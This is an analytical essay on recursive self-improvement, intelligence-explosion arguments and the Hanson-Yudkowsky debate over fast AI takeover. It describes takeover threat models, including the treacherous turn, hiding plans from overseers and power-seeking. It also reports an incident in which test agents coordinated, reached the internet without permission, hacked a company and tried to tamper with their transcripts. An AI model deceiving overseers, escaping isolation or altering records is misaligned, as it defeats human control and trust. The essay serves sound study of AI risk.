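# Could one self-improving AI take over quickly, and does the argument assume too narrow an idea of intelligence?

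## Where the idea comes from and what its terms mean

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems become good enough at AI research to build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn, until machine ability far exceeds human ability. Some writers expect this to take years and to spread across many companies and countries. Others think it could happen within months or less, inside a single system, which could then gain control of the world before anyone could respond. The idea is about sixty years old, and for most of that time it was discussed mainly by mathematicians, philosophers and science-fiction writers. It is now a practical question because AI companies use their own models for much of the work of building the next ones.

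Critics of the fast version say it treats intelligence too simply, as a single quantity that one machine can increase without limit. They argue that human intelligence is a collection of different abilities, and that people owe most of what they can do to other people.

### Good's argument

The classic statement comes from Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, claimed that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and guessed that the first one would contain vast artificial neural circuitry. The argument for an explosion takes up only a few sentences:

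1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses every human being, however clever, in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make.

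Good's last step depends on a condition that people often leave out when they quote him: the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) includes this condition. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century, but no one did.

The first three steps are fairly safe. If people managed to build the first machine, then a better designer than people should manage to build something better than that machine. The argument depends mostly on step 4, because even a long series of improvements does not have to add up to an explosion. Each improvement might be harder to make than the last. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, single out this step because the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to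 find or if some scarce input holds up the whole process. Good took for granted something like the premise that the philosopher David Chalmers called the "proportionality thesis" in 2010. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a collection of passages from Good onwards, quotes it as the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

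### What Vinge, Yudkowsky and Bostrom added

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the name "the singularity" for what comes after step 4. He used it to mean the point at which people have to discard their existing models of the world because those models no longer work. In a 1993 paper, he wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The paper distinguishes a "weakly" superhuman mind, which is a human-level mind running very fast, from a "strongly" superhuman mind, which is better in kind. Vinge doubted that speed alone could produce the strong form, because a dog's mind that ran for a thousand years might still produce no human insight.

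The phrase "recursive self-improvement" is usually associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its risks. Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that he coined it, though they could not establish its origin. A related idea is "seed AI", a system that its makers design from the start to understand and modify itself. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes recursive self-improvement as an AI rewriting its own cognitive algorithms, and compares it to reinvesting the returns on a bond instead of just collecting them. People have improved their tools and knowledge for thousands of years with much the same brains, whereas a seed AI would improve the cognitive algorithms it uses to make improvements.

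A fast AI takeover might end in what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton, but so could a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic. A singleton can also contain many independent agents who pursue their own goals, as a liberal state does. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton. This is a much weaker claim than saying that the first self-improving AI will form one.

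The idea of a decisive strategic advantage links the intelligence explosion to the singleton. Such an advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to gain complete control if it chooses.

### Hard and soft takeoff

"Takeoff" is the period between AI of roughly human ability and AI far beyond it. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff*, a reference entry on an online forum where much of this debate took place, defines a hard takeoff as one lasting minutes, days or months, and a soft takeoff as one lasting years or decades. The distinction matters because the speed determines whether anyone else has time to react. Governments can pass laws and rival companies can catch up over a decade, but they can do very little in a weekend.

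Many current forecasts fall near the border between soft and hard takeoff. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose 2025 essay is in Cunningham's collection, discuss a "software intelligence explosion" that would compress several years of AI progress into one. That is a soft takeoff in calendar time, though it might still seem fast to a legislature.

Rapid change also doesn't require one machine to get far ahead of the rest. The economist Robin Hanson suggested in 2008 that the world economy, which then doubled in about 15 years, could come to double in somewhere between a week and a month. He was describing faster growth across the whole economy.

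### Three meanings of recursive self-improvement

In 2026 the phrase is widely used, but people often mean different things by it. A research note from METR, which measures what AI systems can do, distinguishes the main uses. Everyone agrees that the phrase refers to AI models' abilities feeding back into the improvement of AI models, but they disagree about how much feedback is needed for the phrase to apply.

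Some people, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, count any feedback as recursive self-improvement, and by that standard it began some time ago. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) that developers have for years used one generation of models to help write the code behind the next. This meaning is too broad, because almost every technology has contributed to its own improvement, as when people used hammers to make better hammers.

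A stricter definition reserves the phrase for feedback strong enough to make progress accelerate, so that the percentage growth rate keeps rising. METR attributes this definition to Nathan Lambert, another AI researcher.

The third meaning is full automation. In a widely read essay of June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic use the phrase for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and they add that nobody has reached this point yet. In a newsletter of the same month, which Cunningham also quotes, Clark distinguishes this "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI companies starts to compound.

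Neither acceleration nor full automation guarantees the other. A company could hand all its research to AI and still see progress slow down if the remaining ideas were hard enough to find. Progress could also accelerate while human researchers still did some of the work.

The word "self" is also ambiguous. The forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* separates an "easy" form, in which AIs replace human researchers and build other, better AIs, from a "hard" form, in which a system rebuilds itself and keeps the same memories and goals. Yudkowsky's seed AI was the hard form, while AI companies today are mostly working towards the easy one. The difference may not matter much for the pace of progress, since a better AI is just as capable whether it is a rebuilt system or a new one. But it could matter a good deal for who ends up in control, because a system that builds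 a successor with different goals has not obviously extended its own power.

From here on, "recursive self-improvement" has its broad sense, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones, whatever share of the work humans do. "Self-sustaining acceleration", a term from Cunningham and colleagues, means AI progress that keeps speeding up through AI's own contribution, with no growth in outside inputs such as staff or computing power. "Intelligence explosion" means a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in ability. Some economists, including Cunningham and colleagues, use it only for the stricter case in which ability in a mathematical model reaches infinity in finite time.

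### How companies improve AI systems, and where AI can do the work

A modern AI model is a very large network of adjustable numbers. Training means repeatedly running the network on data and adjusting the numbers to improve its outputs. Companies can make models more capable in several ways, some of which AI can automate much more easily than others.

The crudest way to improve an AI is to train it with more computing power. The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect. AI has the least direct control over this input, because somebody has to make, house and power the chips. AI can help to design chips, and it can rewrite software so that existing chips waste less time. It can also earn money to buy more chips, but that feedback loop is slower because it depends on factories and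 power stations.

Better algorithms let a company get more from the same chips. The usual measure is algorithmic efficiency, or how little computing power it takes to reach a given level of ability. OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in 2019. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to train a model to predict text as well as GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly two and a half times a year. Two estimates that cover the whole process of building a model, not just this first stage of training, put the gain at 3.5 times and 10 times a year. Finding such improvements takes research and programming, so this is where AI labour can most directly improve AI itself. Fortune (2026) reported in June that more than 80% of the code Anthropic merges into its codebase now comes from its model Claude.

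But ideas for better algorithms need testing, mostly by training smaller or trial models. By one estimate, about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs, and the other 90% went to experiments and other training that never directly reached a public product. An AI system can write the code for an experiment, launch it and read the results, but the experiment still needs chips to run on. If AI researchers have to wait for chips to test every promising idea, a hundred times as many of them may make far less than a hundred times the progress.

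Research also involves choosing which experiments are worth running, and here the evidence is less favorable to AI. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a study that gave AI agents the research questions behind unpublished papers and asked the papers' human authors to grade the results. The agents could handle the mechanics of setting up a study, but they did badly at choosing hypotheses, using feedback and noticing that an approach had failed. Salvaggio is arguing a case, and studies of this kind date quickly, but this one shows why "AI does the research" can mean several different things.

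Data is another input. Early language models learned mostly from human-written text. Developers now also train models on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems and programming tasks that come with tests, and reward the attempts that succeed. AI can write such problems, attempt them and check the answers with hardly any human help. Supplying data is harder for AI where no automatic check exists, or where the answer depends on slow events in the outside world, such as the result of a drug trial or a business decision.

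Finally, a company can improve the software around a model, called a harness or scaffold, without changing the model itself. A harness lets a model search the web, run programs, keep notes or split a job among several copies of itself. Because it is ordinary code, an AI can revise it in an afternoon without a new training run, so this is probably the easiest work to hand over to an AI. However, a better harness can only draw out abilities that the model more or less has already.

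AI labour also runs on chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coders had grown a hundredfold in six months. Other researchers might have wanted those chips for experiments.

### Two questions and three charges

Whether one self-improving AI could take over quickly is a separate question from whether the argument for it assumes too narrow an idea of intelligence, because an argument can have a faulty assumption and a true conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI surges ahead in work that is easy to check, such as optimising algorithms, mathematics and coding, while its other abilities lag. Critics of the argument would then be right that intelligence has many sides, but AI would still keep improving itself. Conversely, intelligence could be a single quantity with no upper limit and still rise slowly.

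The charge of narrowness is really three charges, which people often make in one breath.

One complaint is that the argument treats intelligence as a single number, on which every mind ranks above or below every other. It is easy to find passages that seem to do this. Chalmers, in Cunningham's collection, describes superintelligence as AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, which sounds like a distance along one line. Researchers who measure AI also combine many tests into one index for convenience, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Cunningham and colleagues also start from a single variable for ability, but then split it into a "narrow" part that helps AI research and a "broad" part that matters to the economy.

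The argument also assumes that the number has no ceiling. This is separate from treating intelligence as one number, since a single number can have a maximum, as a test score does, and a mind with many distinct abilities might have no limit on any of them. Some ceilings are mundane. If software already gets 50% of the possible performance out of a chip, rewriting it can at most double that performance. It is much harder to say whether the ceilings that matter for an intelligence explosion are just above human ability or very far above it.

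The remaining objection is that the argument places intelligence in one isolated mind, when human discovery depends on language, schools, laboratories and other people's criticism. This objection fits some versions of the idea much better than others. Yudkowsky leaned towards the single-mind view. Readers discussing *Hard Takeoff* quote a remark that if thinking worked better when divided among brains, evolution would have given humans four chimpanzee heads that argued with each other. One reader granted that evolution never had a smooth path to four-headed hominids, but thought the argument survived because two chimpanzee brain hemispheres arguing with each other would be a much less absurd design. Vinge, though, listed large computer networks together with their users among the possible routes to superhuman intelligence, and expected a strongly superhuman mind to be a society of competent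 parts.

In a newer form of the objection, Salvaggio argues that today's AI agents are many instances of the same training, and that improvement needs more diversity than this provides. If that is right, a company could run a million AI researchers at once and still get a range of ideas closer to one researcher's than to a million's.

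## The case that one self-improving system could take over quickly

The argument that a single AI could take over quickly depends on two claims. The first is that AI could contribute enough to its own development for its abilities to rise very fast. The second is that the system that gets ahead could turn its ability into power over everyone else. Good argued only for the first claim, which Chalmers later gave its most careful form.

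### Chalmers's premises

In *The Singularity* (2010), Chalmers rebuilt Good's argument so that readers could see every assumption. In his terms, "AI" is a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is superintelligence, far beyond any human. The argument goes like this:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
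3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line of the argument carries the qualification "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing stops people or machines from using the abilities they have. A war, a ban on the research or a lack of interest in it would be a defeater. Chalmers also chose cautious time scales, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades, so someone who expects a soft takeoff could accept the whole argument.

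Chalmers gives two main reasons to expect human-level AI. First, the brain is a physical machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. Expecting human-level AI was much bolder in 2010 than it is now.

Getting from human-level AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an "extendible" method, a method for making intelligent systems that can itself be easily improved to make more intelligent ones. Training neural networks looks extendible, since developers have been getting better models for over a decade by adding chips and data and improving their algorithms. Having children is not extendible, because parents can't get a cleverer child by doing more of the same.

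Getting from AI+ to AI++ takes more steps. If the first AI+ can build a system that exceeds its own intelligence by at least as much as it exceeds its makers', and each new system can do the same, then enough repetitions will reach any level of intelligence. This step depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that design ability keeps pace with intelligence. He recognized that the thesis might fail. A 10% gain in intelligence might lead to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The improvements could continue indefinitely, but together they would make the AI only about 21% more intelligent than when it started.

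Chalmers writes as if intelligence were a quantity, and many critics object to this. He anticipated the objection and sketched a version of the argument in which a narrower ability amplifies itself and other abilities rise with it. But neither version implies that there will be only one AI++, or that it will take control of anything.

### Yudkowsky on returns to thinking

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) tries to specify the quantity that the proportionality thesis is about, which is how much extra cognitive work a mind gains from the cognitive work it puts into improving cognition.

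Yudkowsky has compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others. The reaction grows only if each split causes, on average, more than one further split. Suppose that every improvement to an AI lets it find further improvements worth 90% as much. The series then adds up to ten times the first improvement, and progress stalls. If each improvement instead leads to further ones worth 110% as much, the fiftieth round after the first is worth over a hundred times as much. A small difference in returns therefore separates a process that stalls from one that explodes, and a project might cross that threshold without much warning.

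Nobody had measured the returns for AI in 2013, so Yudkowsky looked at human evolution. Human brains are three to four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and the two lineages separated some six or seven million years ago. Over the last few million years, natural selection kept producing larger and more capable brains, and this did not seem to require ever stronger selection. A human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, so each increase in intelligence must have been useful enough to make up for the extra energy it required.

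Yudkowsky concludes that improvements in brain design did not bring steeply diminishing returns at any point between apes and humans, and that there is no particular reason to think humans are near an upper limit on intelligence. Bostrom similarly suggests that humans are probably the stupidest species capable of starting a technological civilization, because they started one as soon as they could.

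The argument also holds that evolution had no feedback loop. Clever hominids did not redesign their own brains, so all the improvement came from natural selection, at a roughly steady rate. If steady selection produced steady progress, an AI that gets better at improving itself as its ability grows should make accelerating progress.

This is suggestive, but it draws a large conclusion from one species. Brain size is a poor measure of what an animal can do, and much of the gap between human and chimpanzee achievements may come from language and accumulated culture. Even if Yudkowsky is right about the past, the evidence stops at human level, and an intelligence explosion would happen above it. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the data were thin and called for formal models that researchers could test against several kinds of historical evidence.

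### Bostrom's ratio

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom put the same question as a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort going into the system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort a given improvement takes. At first, people supply all the effort. As the system gets better, it contributes more of the effort itself, and eventually it passes what Bostrom calls the "crossover", where it contributes more than everyone else put together.

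An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on recalcitrance. Suppose an AI starts with an ability of 100, its human developers supply 20 units of effort a year, and recalcitrance starts at 2. Without the AI's help, its ability rises by 20 ÷ 2 = 10 a year. If the AI also supplies effort each year equal to its ability at the start of that year, the first year's gain is (100 + 20) ÷ 2 = 60. Later gains depend on whether further improvements get harder to find.

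| Who does the work, and what happens to recalcitrance | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only; it stays at 2 | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 |
| Humans and AI; it stays at 2 | 100 | 160 | 250 | 385 |
| Humans and AI; it rises in proportion to ability | 100 | 160 | 216 | 271 |
| Humans and AI; it rises with the square of ability | 100 | 160 | 195 | 223 |

The AI passes the crossover at the start in all three cases where it helps, but progress accelerates in only one. Yearly gains stay at around 55 to 60 when recalcitrance rises in proportion to ability, and they shrink when it rises with the square of ability.

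Bostrom thought recalcitrance might well be low around human level, or even fall. A system might be ready except for one missing insight. There might also be a "hardware overhang", meaning the world already has far more computing power than the right program would need, so whoever found the program could scale it up at once. An AI that learned to read with real understanding could absorb most of what people have written in a short time. Visible success would also attract money and talent, which would raise optimisation power. Bostrom concluded that a takeoff would probably be explosive.

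The ratio can't settle this, because it comes close to defining recalcitrance as whatever number makes the equation true. Someone still has to find out how recalcitrance changes as AI improves. Robin Hanson had already replied to Yudkowsky that improvements would come from many places at once, not from a single project.

### From fast improvement to takeover

A system that pulled far ahead would still have to take control. Bostrom starts with the motive. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, and very hard for an AI to achieve once someone has switched it off. An AI with almost any long-term goal would therefore have a reason to gain power, even if nobody had given it a desire for power. This assumes that the AI has lasting goals of its own, that they conflict with what people want, and that its developers failed to notice or fix the conflict.

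One advantage would be speed. Bostrom imagines a simulated brain that runs 10,000 times faster than a biological one and could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. This speed would help with a takeover as long as thinking is what slows the plan down. If the plan depends on factories, deliveries or people's decisions, the system would still have to wait for them.

An AI could also copy itself. It takes more than twenty years to raise and educate a human expert, but a trained model can start work wherever there are chips to run it. The takeover argument assumes that the copies would pursue the same goal and divide the work sensibly. If a thousand copies all had the same idea, they would accomplish little more than one, and if they disagreed, they might expose each other.

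The system also needs strategic skill. Persuading officials, breaking into computer networks and planning against opponents take different skills from AI research. Bostrom answers that a system good enough at improving itself can acquire whatever other skills it lacks. This step therefore assumes either that abilities rise together or that an AI can use its research ability to gain the others. The objection that the argument assumes too narrow an idea of intelligence is strongest here, because an AI could be superhuman at algorithms and mathematics and still be mediocre at politics.

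Then the AI would need physical power. Yudkowsky and Bostrom expected it to get this from new technology, and their usual example is machines that build things atom by atom. Such machines could make more of themselves, and the AI would then no longer depend on people for chips and electricity. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, predicts that AI able to substitute for human researchers would probably compress decades of technological development into years or months. The argument assumes that the AI can design the technology mostly by reasoning and simulation, without years of trial and error in laboratories.

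Finally, the AI has to avoid alarming anyone while people can still stop it. In what Bostrom calls the "treacherous turn", a weak AI with bad goals cooperates because that is its best strategy, then acts on its real goals once nobody can resist. Good behavior in testing would then be poor evidence of good intentions. This step works only if the AI understands its situation, people can't read its plans from its internal workings or written reasoning, and no other AI exposes it.

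That is a long list of assumptions. If there were five, each independent and 80% likely to be true, the chance that all five held would be about a third. Defenders would say the assumptions are not independent, and I think they are partly right, because an AI with great strategic skill would also be better at hiding and at acquiring technology. It might also have several routes to power and need only one. But the argument then depends mostly on strategic skill, which is the ability developers find hardest to train and test.

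### From a lone program to a research workforce

Yudkowsky and Bostrom often pictured a program that rewrites its own code. In the current version of the argument, a company runs huge numbers of AI systems as researchers, and they design the next model much as human staff do now.

The best-known account of how this might happen is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four colleagues published in April 2025. In March 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a model that programs better than any human, a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Its algorithms improve only four times faster as a result, because coding is just one part of research and the other parts limit the pace. By September, a successor is better than people at AI research as a whole. OpenBrain runs 300,000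 copies of it at about 50 times human speed and makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

That successor, Agent-4, has goals its developers did not intend, and they find evidence of this. The scenario then has two possible endings. In one, the company slows down and switches to models it can monitor more easily, and a small committee ends up with enormous power. In the other, the company carries on because of the race with China. Agent-4 designs the next model to be loyal to it, and the new model wins the government's trust and builds a robot economy. The new model then strikes a bargain with its Chinese counterpart, and in 2030 the AIs kill nearly everyone with biological weapons.

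The bad ending includes every step in Bostrom's story, but the winners are two rival AIs of similar strength that reach a deal at humanity's expense, rather than one machine that outran all the others. A takeover could therefore be fast and complete even if no single project had a decisive lead.

Some people who follow the field think AI is progressing faster than in the *AI 2027* scenario. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) puts the measured speed-up at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. In a second post, *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now considers an AI takeover possible within 6 to 12 months.

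### The white paper of September 2026

The most prominent recent statement of the case is much more guarded. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue that an explosion is possible and that governments should prepare for one. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Stan (2026) notes in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity.

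Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce as they get better and faster at research, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems. Chan and colleagues focus on software rather than the slower hardware loop because a company can put an improved model to work almost immediately.

They estimate that once AI reaches expert level, one company could run the equivalent of "at least millions" of top human researchers on the chips it has today. Leading companies now employ thousands. OpenAI's computing power for running models could generate about 10 trillion tokens, or short pieces of text, a day. In one set of research tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens on a job lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by the tokens per job gives 20 million researchers. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range of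 2 million to 200 million.

This estimate covers how much work the chips could support, not how much progress would follow. It assumes that expert-level models will need about as much computing power to run as today's models. It also assumes that the company uses all of its capacity for running models, leaving none for paying customers. The 20 million researchers would still need chips for their experiments.

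One way to estimate the speed of an intelligence explosion is to use *r*, the returns to research effort. It compares how much extra progress comes from a larger workforce with how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Ho and Whitfill's study of three areas of AI research gives central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9.

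With the average of those figures, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as today. If that pace lasted, an ordinary commercial lead of six months would equal about five years of progress at today's pace, which could make it much more dangerous.

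The five-week figure depends heavily on *r*, which nobody knows very well. For two of the three research areas, the range of plausible values extends below 1, where there is no explosion. The historical data come from years when computing power was growing fast, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the extra chips. In that case, *r* would be lower for a company relying on software alone. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which could raise *r*.

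Chan and colleagues list four things that could slow or stop the process:

- Diminishing returns. Easy discoveries run out, and additional researchers duplicate each other's work.
- Limits on computing power and data. Researchers need chips to test ideas, and models need something to learn from.
- Tasks that are hard to automate. If people still have to do some part of the work, the whole process may have to wait for them.
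- Processes that take a fixed amount of time. A large training run can last three months or more.

Computing power looks like the most serious of these. The limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion if useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* replies that better algorithms have made both experiments and training runs more efficient in the past and could keep doing so. But the study behind this concern already accounts for that. If better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for experiments and final training runs by the same proportion, the experiments are still small compared with the models they are supposed to inform. The reply works only if researchers can learn enough from relatively small experiments, and Chan and colleagues say the evidence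 on that is unsettled.

For hard-to-automate tasks, the argument relies on a theoretical model in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research overcomes the bottleneck these tasks create. It has no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress. Developers could get around this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but it is unclear how far that can go.

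The white paper also treats takeover differently from Bostrom, as a danger that could come from a runaway AI or from a government or company that uses AI to escape the usual checks on its power. On runaway AI, it cites an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, hacked the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. This lends some support to the assumptions that copies will cooperate and that AI systems will hide what they are doing. It is much weaker evidence that they could hide it for long, since investigators worked out what had happened.

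The authors also give reasons why an explosion might not lead to takeover. AI might become superhuman in areas such as mathematics and hacking long before it is superhuman in general, which would give people time to respond. New technology might still have to wait for experiments, supply chains and regulators. Rivals might catch up as knowledge spread.

### What 25 AI researchers expected

A list of eminent authors shows that serious people hold a view, but it is weak evidence of how common the view is. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had left such companies. Nine were academics, from PhD students to professors, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

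Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most described the same path, in which models first become very good at coding, then take on parts of research projects, and finally run whole projects themselves. Only two clearly dismissed the idea of recursively self-improving AI. But 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven people raised computing power as a possible limit. Fifteen distinguished carrying out research from coming up with or judging ideas, which they often expected to be harder for AI.

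Most of the researchers at AI companies saw a fairly clear path to automated research through steady improvement of existing methods. Academics more often saw major obstacles that would require conceptual breakthroughs. One PhD student doubted that language models could produce the rare idea that changes a field, partly because even experts can't reliably recognise one in advance.

Where researchers work may explain some of the disagreement. Company researchers said that their leaders encouraged discussion of these scenarios, and one described seeing earlier predictions of failure proved wrong. An academic said that raising the subject at a university could get you "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company staff have seen more of the evidence, but people who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies, and the companies have investors to impress.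 Company leaders have since made bolder claims. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that we are now in the singularity, but adds that humans still choose the research goals and check the results.

The interviews can't show what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and most did not take part. They found ten of the 25 participants through personal recommendations and professional contacts, including some from an AI safety training program, and seven more through published work on subjects such as recursive self-improvement. People who thought the subject silly probably had less reason to spend an hour on an interview. The interviews also took place before the rapid automation of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

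The responses bear more on the improvement loop than on takeover by a single system. Six people were concerned about the concentration of power, and one former company researcher feared that the first organisation to automate AI research would gain permanent control over AI development. Ten of the 20 people who gave a clear view on whether companies would release such systems expected companies to keep them for internal use, which would make a growing lead harder for outsiders to see. But a research scientist at one of the leading companies objected to the "all or nothing" view, in which self-improvement is absent until somebody suddenly makes it work, and expected much more gradual change.

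## The case that improvement will be gradual and spread over many systems

Many people who expect AI to speed up its own development still don't expect one system to get far ahead of the rest of the world. They think improvements will come in small steps from many places, and that rivals will copy or buy most of them. The world could then change enormously without any single AI being able to take over.

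Robin Hanson made the best-known version of this case in late 2008, in a blog debate with Yudkowsky. The posts later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), in which "foom" means a sudden leap in ability. Yudkowsky expected such a leap to take weeks or hours and to happen in one place. Hanson's forecast of a world economy that doubles in weeks suggests he was open to very fast growth, but he doubted that it would be concentrated in one place.

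### Can one project outgrow the economy it buys from?

Hanson imagines a company called UberTool that has found a set of tools unusually good at improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements secret until it can dominate most industries. Few investors would believe this plan, but Hanson knew of a real team that had come close to trying it. In 1962 the computer engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to make tools that would help people make better tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart was right about where computers were going, yet the team never became radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thinks this is because useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and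 users.

The software engineer Ramez Naam made a similar point about Intel in 2010. Intel designs its chips on computers that run on earlier chips, so each generation helps design the next, but the company's growth slowed as it got larger. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding quotes Naam and adds that even a million times as many programmers would soon run short of hardware and energy, so further progress would depend on improving the whole economy.

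Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak. Suppose a team makes its tools 50% better, but the tools account for only 5% of its performance. The team becomes 2.5% better, which may not be enough to find the next improvement. If the tools accounted for half of its performance, the gain would be 25%. Copying and pasting text saves a writer some time, but the writer still has to think of the argument. An AI that improved its own thinking would be improving a much larger part of the job. The same reply applies to Intel, since giving engineers faster computers helps less than making the engineers think faster.

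A lone AI project would depend on other people's work. Yudkowsky himself calculated that a group that creates only 1% of the progress it uses gains 0.5% when it makes its own work 50% better. To pull away from everyone else, an AI project would have to do most of the relevant work itself, including making its equipment. Yudkowsky thought that machines able to build things atom by atom might allow this. Hanson answered that production doesn't generally become more local as technology improves, because large central plants are often cheaper. Chan and colleagues avoid much of this problem by focusing on software, which a company can improve using chips it already has.

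Hanson also argued that the pioneers of each major economic change have gained less than the pioneers of the one before. At most a few thousand early humans became the ancestors of everyone alive today. When farming spread, incoming farmers contributed perhaps 20% to 50% of the later population in the places Hanson considered, and the rest came from locals who had learned to farm. Western Europe started the Industrial Revolution, but Hanson estimates that this gave its people less than a 2.5-fold advantage in descendants. Ideas had become easier to copy, and trading partners shared in one another's gains. But the number of descendants is a poor measure of control, since by 1914 a few European states ruled nearly all of Africa and much of Asia.

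Yudkowsky thought AIs would find it hard to share what they learned, because two systems might store the same knowledge in such different forms that each would find it easier to learn from scratch than to buy from the other. Hanson expected commercial pressure to produce common standards, as it had for cars and programming languages. So far, Hanson looks more right about this, since rival companies build similar neural networks, train them on much of the same public text and hire one another's researchers. But rivals would learn less from a company that kept its best models to itself.

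A short lead also matters more when everything happens faster. Hanson was thinking mainly of computer simulations of human brains, and expected the leading project to be no more than about a year ahead. Yudkowsky replied that if the simulations ran a thousand times faster than people, even a one-day lead could be decisive, because it would give the leader nearly three years of extra thinking time.

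### Many small gains or a few deep insights

This disagreement rested on another about what makes a mind capable. Hanson distinguished a mind's "architecture", or overall design, from its "content", the many particular things it knows and can do. Content builds up gradually, and projects can share it. If content matters most, a single clever design is unlikely to put one project far ahead.

Hanson's example was the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, who in the 1980s built Eurisko, a program that could revise some of its own rules, and concluded that AIs learned slowly because they knew so little. Lenat then started Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Hanson found the reasoning plausible. Yudkowsky thought Cyc was hopeless, and compared it to a dictionary program with a great many words. He argued from chimpanzees that fairly small differences in design can matter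 enormously. Their brains have mostly the same areas as human brains, but nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France.

The success of language models partly supports both Yudkowsky and Hanson. Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, since general learning methods did far better than typing in facts. But the models needed a vast amount of human writing to learn from, and they improved through more data, more chips and many refinements to their design, which is closer to what Hanson expected. Hanson calculated that twenty deep insights, each making a system twice as effective, would together make it a million times as effective. He asked what evidence there was that such insights would come in quick succession, and there is still little in the history of AI.

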